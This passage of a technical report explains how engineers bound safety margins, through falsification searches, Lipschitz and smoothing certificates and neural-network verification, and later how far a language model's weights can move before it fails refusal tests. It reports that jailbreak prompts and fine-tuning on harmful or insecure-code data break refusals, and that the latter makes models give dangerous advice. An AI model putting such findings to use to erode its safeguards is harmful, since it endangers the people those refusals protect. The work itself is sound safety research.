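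The heuristic did worse than the plain two-layer search on two systems. For cruise control it found more failures, 110 against 43, but the nearest was farther away. For the water tank it found fewer failures and none as close. The number of failures is a poor guide to how close the nearest one is. The one-layer search found 300 in the water tank, over five times as many as the plain two-layer search, but none closer. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues report only the best distance from three runs, not how much the runs varied. The upper bounds are valid whichever method produced them, so the best are 0.110 for cruise control and 0.296 for the water tank. Engineers with enough computing time can run several methods and keep the smallest distance.

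The inner search can also miss failures. If 100 simulations under some conditions produce no failure, the method treats those conditions as safe, although the next simulation might have failed.

### Newer searches

Several 2026 papers present more efficient ways to find failures, though most of these methods don't search for the nearest one. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model to search for failures. The model receives the safety requirement, the names of the system's inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier simulations, including the outputs at the moment when the system came closest to breaking the requirement. It then proposes one new input to simulate, and the cycle repeats. On 14 of 21 requirements from a standard competition, this method found a failure in fewer simulations on average than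 existing tools did.

On six requirements, the language model typically found a violation with its first simulation. The input names probably explain much of this. In one task, a car must stay below a speed of 120 for its first 20 seconds, and full throttle with no braking breaks the limit. Anyone who reads the word "throttle" would try that early, but a numerical optimiser gets only ten unnamed numbers. The method looks for any violation, however extreme the input, so it does not measure a margin by itself. It could serve as the inner search in tolerance falsification, which has to find a bad run quickly under conditions the outer search has already chosen.

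*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a single-author company paper, focuses on the boundary between success and failure for robot arms that pick up objects. Kim ran 20,000 simulations varying up to eight quantities, including friction and the object's mass, and then 10,000 more where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. Kim defines the boundary as the point where the robot succeeds half the time, but requires a grasp success rate of at least 92% before deployment. Success would normally drop below 92% well before it reaches 50%, so the distance to Kim's boundary would overstate the margin for that requirement.

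To find the nearest rewording that causes a failure, Paul and colleagues tried the closest rewordings first. Their search needed only about 14 or 15 programs per task on average. The distance it finds equals the true margin only if their list contains every closer rewording, which they concede is difficult or impossible to establish. Otherwise, the distance is only an upper bound on the margin.

### Why random directions mislead

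Testers without a good optimiser often pick random directions and move away from nominal along each one until the system fails. When many quantities can vary, the resulting upper bound on the margin can be far too high.

Suppose the conditions consist of k quantities on comparable scales, and the boundary of the safe region is flat and lies at distance m. Let w be the direction that leads straight to the boundary and u a random direction, both of length 1. Moving a distance t along u brings the system only t(u · w) closer to the boundary, where u · w is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The system therefore reaches the boundary at

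t = m / (u · w)

For half of all directions, u · w is zero or negative and the system never reaches the boundary. For a random direction, the squares of the k components of u add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/k. Since u · w is the component of u along w, its typical size is 1/√k. In the other half of directions, the typical distance to failure is therefore about √k times m.

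With 100 quantities, that is about ten times the true margin. Trying more random directions helps little when there are many quantities. The chance that a random direction leads to a failure within twice the margin is one in three for two quantities, about one in 17 for ten, and about one in 20 million for a hundred. Measuring slopes is far more efficient. If the performance margin falls at a steady rate, one test at nominal and one test with a small change to each of the 100 quantities in turn are enough to calculate w, and bisection along w then finds the nearest failure.

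Real boundaries curve, so √k is only a guide. Searching in random directions works well if failures surround the nominal point at similar distances, but it almost always misses failures confined to a small pocket. The gap between random and worst directions can be largest for changes to a language model's weights, which number in the billions.

### When the same conditions give different results

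If a system's behaviour varies from run to run and the requirement limits the failure rate, one failed run does not prove that the conditions are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring every possible run to succeed. Their distances are upper bounds on the margin under that rule, but an operator who accepts occasional failures may have a larger margin.

Showing that the failure rate is below the ceiling takes many runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs. Checking a ceiling of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs at each point. A bisection that checks ten points needs ten times as many, and each point adds another chance of passing a point whose failure rate is above the ceiling. To keep the overall risk of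 this error to 5%, engineers can allow 0.5% per point, which raises the requirement to about 5,300 clean runs at each.

Requiring runs with no overshoots also rejects some safe conditions. Suppose the robot's delay varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 s, as before, and the ceiling is one overshoot in 1,000 stops. The lowest safe friction is then about 0.452. On a floor with a friction of 0.46, the robot overshoots about once in 2,800 stops, which is within the ceiling. But the chance of 3,000 stops without an overshoot is only about one in three, so this floor would usually fail the test.

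Testers can allow some failures if they add more runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many runs it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is at most 5%. With no failures, 45 runs are enough. One failure raises the number to 77, ten to 306, and a hundred to 2,275. The closer the true rate is to 5%, the more runs testers need, and if it is exactly 5%, no number of runs is enough. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. That saves effort, but their calculation assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance. Testers who keep checking and stop at the first pass need a stricter threshold.

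Some conditions near the boundary will remain undecided. GS and colleagues disturbed the observations and actions of a simulated four-legged robot at nine combinations of strengths, with 10,000 runs for each. At one combination, the robot failed in 4.64% of runs, below the 5% ceiling, but it did not pass because the upper confidence limit was 5.14%. This result doesn't show that the conditions are unsafe, so they can't be used as an upper bound on the margin. When both disturbances were at their strongest, the robot failed in 6.35% of runs, which is far enough above 5%, given 10,000 runs, to count as a failure and provide an upper bound.

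### What a search report should state

To interpret an upper bound on the margin, a reader must know how thoroughly the engineers searched. A report should name the search method and give the total budget, the number of runs at each point, and how many times the engineers repeated the whole search. It should list the quantities they varied, the range of each, and whether they tested combinations, chose directions at random or followed gradients. It should also state the norm and scaling used to measure distance, and include the failing conditions so that others can reproduce them, preferably on the real system. Undecided points should be listed separately.

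For the robot, a useful entry would be "overshoots at a friction of 0.437 and a delay of 0.252 s, about 2.4 standard deviations from nominal; slope-following search over friction and delay only; load and floor slope not varied". If the engineers find no failure, they should report the same details of the search and leave the upper bound blank.

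## Proving that no failure lies closer

A lower bound on the margin means that the system stays safe under all conditions within that distance of nominal. Tests can establish this only for the conditions tested, so engineers also need an assumption or a proof that covers the rest.

The assumption can be simple. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers accept that a more slippery floor or a slower sensor never shortens the stopping distance. They test the robot with both quantities 1.7 standard deviations worse than nominal, at a friction of 0.464 and a delay of 0.268 s, and it stops safely in 1.79 m. All conditions within a straight-line distance of 1.7 standard deviations from nominal have at least as much grip and no more delay than the test, so the robot is safe in all of them and its margin is at least 1.7. But if the robot needed more distance to stop on a floor of medium grip than on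 a more slippery one, the assumption would be false and the test would not prove this bound.

A proof that a network is safe has to use a range that certainly contains every output the network can produce, even if that range is too wide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called SobolBox that instead searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that the network is safe if none of those it finds breaks the limit. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" because the true range of outputs may be wider than the range found.

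### Bounding the slope

Let g(e) be a safety score that is at least 0 exactly when the system is safe. For the robot, g can be the performance margin, 1.8 m minus the stopping distance. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

g(e) ≥ g(e₀) − L · d(e, e₀)

Under unsafe conditions g(e) is below 0, so L · d(e, e₀) must be greater than g(e₀). Every failure is therefore farther from nominal than g(e₀)/L, which gives

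m ≥ g(e₀) / L

L is a Lipschitz constant. If the engineers can justify L only within some distance R of nominal, their lower bound on the margin is the smaller of g(e₀)/L and R.

Under nominal conditions, the robot stops with 0.435 m to spare. Each standard deviation of extra delay adds 0.12 m to the stopping distance. Each standard deviation of lost friction adds 0.10 m under nominal conditions, but 0.19 m at a friction of 0.44, the most slippery floor within R = 2 standard deviations. Within that distance, the combined slope is at most L = √(0.19² + 0.12²), or about 0.224, so the margin is at least 0.435/0.224 = 1.94 standard deviations. Setting R to 3 includes more slippery floors, which raises L to 0.308 and lowers the bound to 1.42. The best choice, R = 1.96, gives a lower bound of 1.96, compared with a true margin of 2.39.

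Measuring the slope only at nominal gives 0.157 and a "lower bound" of 2.77, although the robot already overshoots at 2.39. Taking more samples makes such an overestimate less likely but still possible. The CLEVER method measures a network's slope at many random points near an input and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the largest slope in the region. According to the manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the software caps the score at the radius of the sampled region because the estimate might not apply farther out.

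The estimate can also be wrong inside the region. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) argues that the method "fails to provide a lower bound" when a network's measured slopes are misleadingly small. Suppose the robot's software switches to gentler braking below a friction of 0.5, and the stopping distance jumps there. Slopes measured on either side would look ordinary, and random samples would almost never land on the jump. Small slopes also mislead searches that follow them, so the upper bound and the supposed lower bound can both be too high, and their agreement is then no evidence that either is right.

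For a neural network, engineers can calculate a valid L by multiplying the largest slopes of its layers. The product is often far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a change tenfold, so the product is 100, although the two layers together leave every input unchanged. The lower bound is then a hundred times smaller than it needs to be.

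Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network's layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and from other operations whose slope is at most 1. The product for the whole network is therefore also at most 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, while Hu and colleagues trained image classifiers with one to two billion. The method doesn't carry over to ordinary language models, because it replaces the attention operation that they use to combine information from different words. The slope of attention is hard to control.

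### Checking every case

If a system and its surroundings have finitely many states, a computer can check all of them. Meira-Góes and colleagues, whose comparison of two radiation machines exposed the Therac-25's bug, describe the surroundings as states joined by transitions, such as a nurse pressing a key. They treat a change in conditions as a set of extra transitions that the designers did not expect. They compute every set that the system tolerates and that cannot be enlarged without making the system unsafe or breaking a stated limit on what the surroundings can do.

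Trying all the sets one by one is hopeless. In the Therac-25 model, the surroundings have 5 states and there are 9 actions, which allow up to 225 transitions and more than 2²⁰⁰ sets of extra ones. The algorithm instead adds every possible transition at once and works out which ones to remove:

1. It finds the states from which the expected transitions alone never lead to an error.
2. It picks a group of these states and removes every extra transition that leaves the group. The extra transitions that remain form a tolerated set.
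3. It repeats this for every group and discards any tolerated set that lies inside a larger one.

The number of groups doubles with each additional state, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially. The plain algorithm reached its five-minute time limit on all seven case-study models. A version that skips redundant groups gives the same answer and finished each model in under five seconds on a laptop.

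One case study is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medicine. The nurse is expected to plug the pump in, program the dose, give the treatment, switch the pump off and unplug it. To be safe, the pump must never give medicine after a power failure. The analysis took 1.9 seconds and found a single largest tolerated set, with four extra actions. Three let the nurse change settings before treatment and the fourth lets them switch the pump off early, but the pump does not tolerate being unplugged unexpectedly.

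Meira-Góes and colleagues chose not to reduce robustness to a number, but the smallest number of extra transitions that makes a system unsafe can serve as a margin. The pump has only one largest tolerated set, so any transition outside that set that the stated limits allow makes the pump unsafe on its own. The margin is 1, even though the pump tolerates four other extra actions at once. This result is exact for the model but doesn't cover faults the model leaves out, such as a battery that reports the wrong charge.

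### Proofs about existing neural networks

A network's inputs can usually take too many values to check one by one, so verification tools check whole regions of inputs. Many calculate a range wide enough to contain every output the network could produce from a region. If the whole range is safe, the region is too. Otherwise the tool can split the region and check each part, while also looking for an input that breaks the requirement.

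To measure a margin this way, engineers use the tool to check whether every input within a distance r of the nominal input is safe, and bisect on r. This bisection doesn't miss pockets of failures, because a proof for one distance also covers every smaller distance. The largest r with a proof is a lower bound on the margin. The tool ran out of time at the distances between this bound and the nearest failure found.

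The yearly VNN-COMP contest shows what such tools attempt. In 2025, eight teams took part, on 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A network's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any tool proved it safe.

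The difficulty depends on the type of network and the changes allowed, as well as on size. The 138-million-parameter network is an image classifier, and some of the problems set for it change only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to analyse. The two vision transformers built for the contest have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers cut the number of layers. The problems set for them allow each brightness value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Today's large language models have billions of parameters, so this kind of proof is very far from covering them.

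Even a finished proof depends on the tool and the arithmetic used. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounding, so a result very close to the limit can change from one computer to another. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give only 10 for a right one. When two tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which one is right.

### Averaging over noise

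Randomised smoothing replaces the system with an averaged version that is easier to prove things about. Suppose the delivery robot uses a network to label camera images "person" or "clear". The smoothed version makes many copies of each image, adds random noise from a bell curve to every brightness value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

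σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof works by finding the worst possible network. Changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. For a given p, the probability of the winning label falls most in a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, where it drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This reaches one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p gives the winning label with at least this probability after the same shift.

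Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so engineers estimate it from samples and use a lower confidence limit. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the network labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "person". The 99.9% lower limit on p is 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. The simple slope argument also works here, because averaging limits the slope of p to about 0.4/σ however abruptly the original network's output changes, but it gives a radius of only 0.61.

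A radius of 1.15 covers changing one brightness value from fully dark to fully bright, or changing all 150,528 values in a typical colour image by only about three-quarters of the smallest digital step each. Whether that is enough depends on whether the engineers expect a few dead pixels or a change in lighting.

More noise increases σ but usually lowers p, because the network can no longer recognise the image. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) notes that these standard settings leave a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image. An engineer who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten false certificates.

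The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. If the robot runs the original network, a tiny change to the image could still make it miss a person. Processing the smoothed classifier's 100 noisy copies one after another, at one millisecond each, would add 0.1 s to the robot's delay and use up most of its 0.145 s delay margin. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds the noise to a language model's weights instead of its input, and its guarantee likewise covers only the model averaged over noisy weights.

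Other methods use random noise without producing a lower bound. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) estimate how often a random change to an image leads to a confident wrong answer. They fit a bell curve to the network's scores for wrong labels, transforming the scores first if necessary. For one image, they calculated that 99.98% of changes up to a given size were harmless. If that estimate is right, the other 0.02% are failures, so the margin is smaller than the size tested.

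### Why curvature at one point is not enough

Some researchers estimate a safe distance from curvature, which measures how quickly a slope changes. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, do this for changes to a language model's weights. They start with the loss, the number that training reduces, which here measures how far the model is from preferring safe answers to unsafe ones. If ℓ is the current loss, τ the highest acceptable loss and λ the largest curvature in any direction, the safe radius is approximately

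√( 2(τ − ℓ) / λ )

The formula comes from approximating the loss as quadratic around a minimum. The slope there is zero, so moving a distance δ away raises the loss by at most about ½λδ². The formula gives the δ at which the loss reaches τ. With a loss of 0.2 at the minimum, a threshold τ of 0.7 and a curvature λ of 4, the radius is 0.5.

This does not prove that no failure lies closer. Training rarely stops exactly at the minimum of the loss, and any remaining slope shrinks the radius. With a slope of 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the radius falls from 0.5 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues include the slope when they approximate the worst loss nearby, but leave it out of the formula for the radius.

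The curvature can also increase away from the current weights. Suppose the loss along one direction is 0.2 + 2x² + 100x⁴. At x = 0 the slope is zero and the curvature is 4, so the formula again gives 0.5, but the loss passes 0.7 at about x = 0.25. The same error is milder for the robot. Approximating its stopping distance from the slope and curvature at nominal puts the nearest failure at 2.49 standard deviations. That is closer than the 2.77 from the slope alone, but still above the true margin of 2.39.

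A valid bound needs a limit on the curvature throughout the region, just as the slope argument needs a limit on the slope. In the example with x⁴, the curvature is at most 36.7 within 0.165 of the starting point. With that limit, the formula gives a radius of 0.165, which is now a true lower bound on the distance at which the loss passes 0.7. Yang and colleagues give no such limit for a language model, and their appendix does not bound the error of the approximation.

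Even a proof that the loss stays below τ would not rule out a dangerous answer to a particular request, because the loss is an average over many pairs of answers. The curvature in the main formula also covers only a small set of weights that Yang and colleagues identify as critical to safety, so the formula does not account for changes to other weights. They write of "stronger safety guarantees", but the formula gives only an estimate of the radius. That estimate may still help in comparing training methods, if tests confirm that a larger estimated radius goes with a larger distance to failure.

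### Reporting the margin as an interval

When engineers have both a proof and a search, they should report the margin as an interval. The slope argument shows that the robot's margin is at least 1.96 standard deviations, and the search found an overshoot at 2.40, so the margin lies between 1.96 and 2.40. A safety claim should rest on the lower end. The proof covers a customer requirement of 1.8 standard deviations, and the overshoot rules out a requirement of 2.6. Whether the robot can tolerate 2.2 is still unknown, so the engineers cannot yet claim that it meets that requirement.

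More work on the proof can settle such cases. If the engineers again assume that slippery floors and slow sensors never shorten the stopping distance, each safe test also shows that all milder conditions are safe. Five well-chosen tests, including one with friction 1.37 and delay 2.20 standard deviations worse than nominal, cover every point within 2.2 standard deviations of nominal, which narrows the interval for the margin to between 2.2 and 2.40.

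The lower bound from the proof and the upper bound from a known failure must apply to the same system, safety requirement and distance measure. For example, a smoothed classifier's certified radius cannot be paired with an attack on the original network. The report should also give the assumption or confidence level behind the lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound and the failure is reproducible, the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong.

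Without a proof, the lower end of the interval for the margin is 0. The nearest known failure for the simulated car in CarRun lies at 0.156, so the interval is 0 to 0.156. The search alone does not show that the car tolerates changes of 0.1.

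## How far a language model's weights can change before it becomes unsafe

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. The weights change when someone trains the model further or compresses it by rounding them to fewer digits. The weights can therefore serve as the conditions e, with the released weights as the nominal point and the size of the change as the distance.

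The safety requirement usually comes from a refusal test. Researchers send the model harmful requests, such as one for a tutorial on writing computer viruses, and count how often it complies. If a developer allows the model to comply with at most 5% of the requests, the margin is the smallest change to the weights that raises the rate above 5%.

### Random changes and the safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, plotted harmful compliance against the size of a random change to the weights. They drew a random direction and scaled it so that a change of size 0.1 altered each layer by 10% of that layer's size. They moved the weights along this direction in 20 steps, from −0.5 to 0.5, and sent the model 80 harmful requests at each step.

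Peng and colleagues did this for four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna families. In all four, compliance stayed low near the original weights and then rose abruptly farther away. They call the region of low compliance the "safety basin" because the plot has a flat floor and steep walls. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 than for the 7-billion-weight one.

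How far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe depends on the direction. Along one random line, LLaMA2 at −0.25 began a fluent answer to the request about viruses. At 0.25 it still refused, although it could no longer add up a company's spending over two years. At −0.5 and 0.5 it produced gibberish. The test counts any answer without typical refusal phrases as compliance, including gibberish, so the outer parts of the plot overstate the danger. The fluent answer at −0.25, however, is a real failure. Peng and colleagues also found the basin shape when they used a second list of requests and when another language model judged the answers.

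The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Removing the default prompt from an older Mistral model cut its safety score, an average over random changes to the weights, from 74 to 21. The basin also depends on which requests are used to test the model. When Peng and colleagues tried six known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) on LLaMA2, four worked on the original weights. If the safety requirement covers those prompts, the original weights already fail it and the margin is zero.

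### VISAGE is an average

The safety score is called VISAGE. Let S(α) be the percentage of harmful requests the model complies with after a random change of size α, and let S_max be 100. Then

VISAGE = E[ S_max − S(α) ], for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, with S(α) < S_max

Here E means the average. Peng and colleagues average the result over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer model.

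VISAGE is not a robustness margin, because it does not measure the smallest weight change that makes a model unsafe. A model could refuse everything along all three random lines and still fail after a tiny change in a fourth direction, and its score would not reflect that failure.

Another problem is that the condition S(α) < S_max, read literally, excludes every sample in which the model complies with all the requests. Suppose one model refuses everything up to a change of 0.1 and complies with everything beyond it, while another switches at 0.4. Both score 100, because the average leaves out all the failures. If the failures counted as zero, the scores would be 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest that future work should measure the basin's width separately.

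Peng and colleagues argue that the VISAGE score indicates how risky further training would be, even when models do about equally well on an ordinary refusal test. With unchanged weights, LLaMA2 complied with 0.19% of 520 requests, LLaMA3 with 0.38%, Mistral with 1.15% and Vicuna with 2.5%. To see whether the score predicts how well a model withstands further training, Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA2, which scored 85, and Vicuna, which scored 73, on small sets of harmful examples. After training on the smallest set, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2% of the requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After the largest set, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%.

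The differences go in the predicted direction, but two models are very little evidence, and both became unsafe by any reasonable standard. The score is also imprecise, since Vicuna with its default prompt scores 77 instead of 73 elsewhere in the same paper.

### The worst direction

Chen and colleagues, whose guarantee for a model averaged over noisy weights was described earlier, compared changing the weights in random directions with changing them in the worst direction they could find. To sample random directions, they added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to every weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the refusal score exactly unchanged at a standard deviation of 0.01, and over 65% do at 0.02.

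The paper reports inconsistent noise scales. It gives the scale at which the model still refuses at least 90% of the time as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another, and in its raw results the model loses all coding ability at 0.006. The width of the basin is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten.

Chen and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the worst direction, the one in which a change of fixed size did the most damage. Every ability they tested had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted along that direction. This happened with models from three developers, so the worst direction has almost no flat region.

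The effect of further training usually lies between these extremes. Chen and colleagues tested models at different distances along the direction in which training had moved the weights. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's later version behaved much like a random one. Training on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions, gave a narrower basin. When the training used harmful examples, refusals dropped off quickly while performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so a test of general ability would have missed the damage.

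Training can make a model unsafe even when the data contains no harmful requests. Other researchers had found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues found that the safety basin is much narrower in the direction this training moves the weights than in the direction of training on secure code. General knowledge held up equally well in both directions.

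They also measured how far several kinds of training move the weights, using the straight-line distance:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Short training on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| Training on Alpaca, small steps | 0.25 |
| Training on Alpaca, larger steps | 3.14 |
| The developer's own later version | 152 |
| Random noise at a scale of 0.003 | 251 |
| The developer's specialised mathematics model | 1,821 |

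Chen and colleagues treat 251 as the size of the basin and conclude that common training runs stay inside it. By that measure the harmful training also stays inside, since it moves the weights less than a three-thousandth of the distance to the edge. The figure applies only to random directions, so a developer can't use it as a safe limit on further training.

Compression may be closer to adding random noise, because rounding spreads small errors over all the weights. But those errors depend on the weights, so the noise experiments are only indirect evidence about compressed models.

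### What surviving random noise proves

The wide basin and the nearly absent one are compatible because random noise moves the model very little along any single direction chosen in advance. Random searches overstate a margin for the same reason. The model has about 7 billion weights, so noise with a scale of 0.003 moves it a total distance of √(7 billion) × 0.003, or 251, but only about 0.003 along any such direction.

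The same reasoning gives a weak guarantee for the worst direction. Let p be the average share of harmful requests that the model handles safely when its weights carry noise of scale σ. If further training then moves the weights by a distance D, Chen and colleagues' bound says that the average share under the same noise is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the smoothing certificates. The bound holds for any training, including training on harmful examples. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed share falls to one half at a distance of 0.0038. The harmful training in the table moved the weights about 18 times as far. If the correct scale is 0.03, the guarantee reaches 0.038, which is still only about half the distance of the harmful training.

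A wide basin therefore guarantees some tolerance in the worst direction, but far less than any of the training runs in the table would need. The guarantee covers only the noise-averaged model, and only the average over all requests, so it gives no lower bound on the margin of the ordinary model that people use. If the harmful training in the table broke the model's refusals, as Chen and colleagues describe for this kind of training, the margin of ordinary Qwen2.5-7B is between 0 and 0.071.

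### How sharp the edge is

Peng and colleagues describe the drop in safety as a step, whereas general ability declined gradually in their tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this contrast to the choice of measure. Peng and colleagues had scored general ability by the probabilities the model gave to different answers, which change smoothly with the weights. When Chen and colleagues instead scored whole answers as right or wrong, general ability also stayed flat at first and then collapsed. When they used probabilities, the curve for Qwen2.5-7B was smooth.

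A gradual change in a model's behavior can easily look sudden if the model always gives its most probable response during testing. Suppose a growing change to the weights lowers the probability that the model refuses a request from 99% to 60% and then to 40%. The model refuses at 99% and at 60%, and complies at 40%, so the test doesn't detect the first drop. If the refusal probability for many requests falls below 50% at about the same size of weight change, the measured compliance rate jumps.

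Peng and colleagues made their models always choose the most probable next word. Most products choose words partly at random, so a product with a 60% chance of refusing might comply with two requests in five while the test still counted it as safe. A developer who wants to measure a product's margin should run the test with the product's own settings and repeat each request.

Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than an effect of this threshold. They added noise to the weights nine times and asked each version for help hacking a government database. All nine refused, in different words, so the noise was large enough to change what the model wrote. But this does not show how close any version was to complying, and the probability of a refusal could have fallen even though every version refused.

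The edge can be gradual, even when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Along one random direction, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 with no noise to 0.80 at a noise scale of 0.003, 0.54 at 0.0045 and 0.11 at 0.0055. A model from the same family with half a billion weights had no clear flat region. Peng and colleagues' steps were about 0.05 apart, so a decline narrower than that would look vertical on their plot.

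The margin depends only on where compliance crosses the ceiling, not on how steeply it rises there. The smooth measure is more useful for finding that point, because it can show that refusals are weakening before the first one fails, and it gives an optimiser a gradient to follow.

### Training that tries to stay inside

Peng and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, mixing safe examples into the training data. With equal numbers of harmful and safe examples, compliance stayed below 2% in both LLaMA2 and Vicuna, compared with over 95% after training on the harmful examples alone. The remedy requires a supply of safe examples and protects only models whose trainer chooses to add them.

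Another approach is to widen the basin before anyone trains the model further. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights throughout the original training of a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. They then trained it further on web text and measured its loss on the original data, where a higher loss means the model has forgotten more. At the longest distance they measured, the loss had risen from 3.11 to 6.69, compared with a rise from 3.05 to 8.53 for a model trained without the added noise.

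Adding noise therefore helped, but Chen and colleagues also treat the damage from random noise as an upper limit on the damage from harmless training. Their own results are inconsistent with this limit at equal distances, because random noise raised the noise-trained model's loss to only 3.52 even at a hundred times the distance of the web-text training. Noise tolerance also doesn't reliably predict which training methods lead to less forgetting. A model trained with dropout, which disturbs the network's internal signals, tolerated noise better than the standard model but forgot more in the later training. These experiments measured forgetting and did not test refusals.

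In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit the direction in which training can move a model's weights. They define the alignment direction as the model's weights after safety training minus its weights before. Llama-2 tolerated a change of 0.129 along this direction but only 0.0099 along the direction of harmful training. For Gemma-2, the figures were 0.307 and 0.0046. They describe the safe region as a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and thin in another, so the thin direction limits the margin, as with the strip discussed earlier.

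The formula for these tolerances takes the largest weight change at which the model still passes the test. If a model fails after a small change but passes again after a larger one, the formula gives the larger number and overstates the margin.

AsFT adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ · ‖the part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When one training example in ten was harmful, ordinary training of Llama-2 on a news-sorting task left it giving unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests. With AsFT the figure was 4.0%, and accuracy on the task was 84.3% either way. For Llama-3, AsFT reduced unsafe answers from 73.6% to 15.2%, a large improvement that still leaves the model far above a 5% ceiling.

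Why AsFT works is less certain. Harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, but so are random updates, because nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular when there are billions of weights. The penalty may therefore work mainly by keeping the weights from moving far in any direction, rather than by blocking harmful directions specifically. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only the part of the update along the alignment direction, and found no benefit. We would expect this under either explanation, since that penalty leaves almost the whole update unconstrained. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on the size of the update would help settle the question.

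*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) selects training examples by their gradients, which show how strongly each example would change the weights. From 15,000 harmless examples, it drew three sets of 3,000, one with the largest gradients, one with medium gradients and one at random, and trained two models on each set. The table gives each model's VISAGE score and harmful compliance rate.

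| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen-2.5-7B: compliance | LLaMA-3.1-8B: VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Strongest pull | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random selection | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Medium pull | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

Even randomly selected harmless examples raised Qwen's compliance sixfold. Choosing examples with a medium pull prevented most of the damage, although only LLaMA's compliance stayed below 5%, and only slightly. Many of the examples with the strongest pull called for very short answers, in sharp contrast to the long ones these models normally give. In a separate comparison over a series of tasks, examples with the weakest pull preserved refusals even better but lowered task performance by one or two points.

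These results also count against using VISAGE to compare models. Within each model, a higher score after training went with lower compliance. But Qwen had a higher score than LLaMA before training and was less safe after all three kinds of training, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues' claim implies. Bach and colleagues set the range of random changes separately for each model, so the scores may not be comparable between models.

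### Whether safety sits in particular weights

If a known set of weights controlled refusals, a developer could freeze those weights and let training change the rest. Several research groups have published methods for finding such a set, which they call a safety region. This differs from the safe region S, which consists of settings of all the weights.

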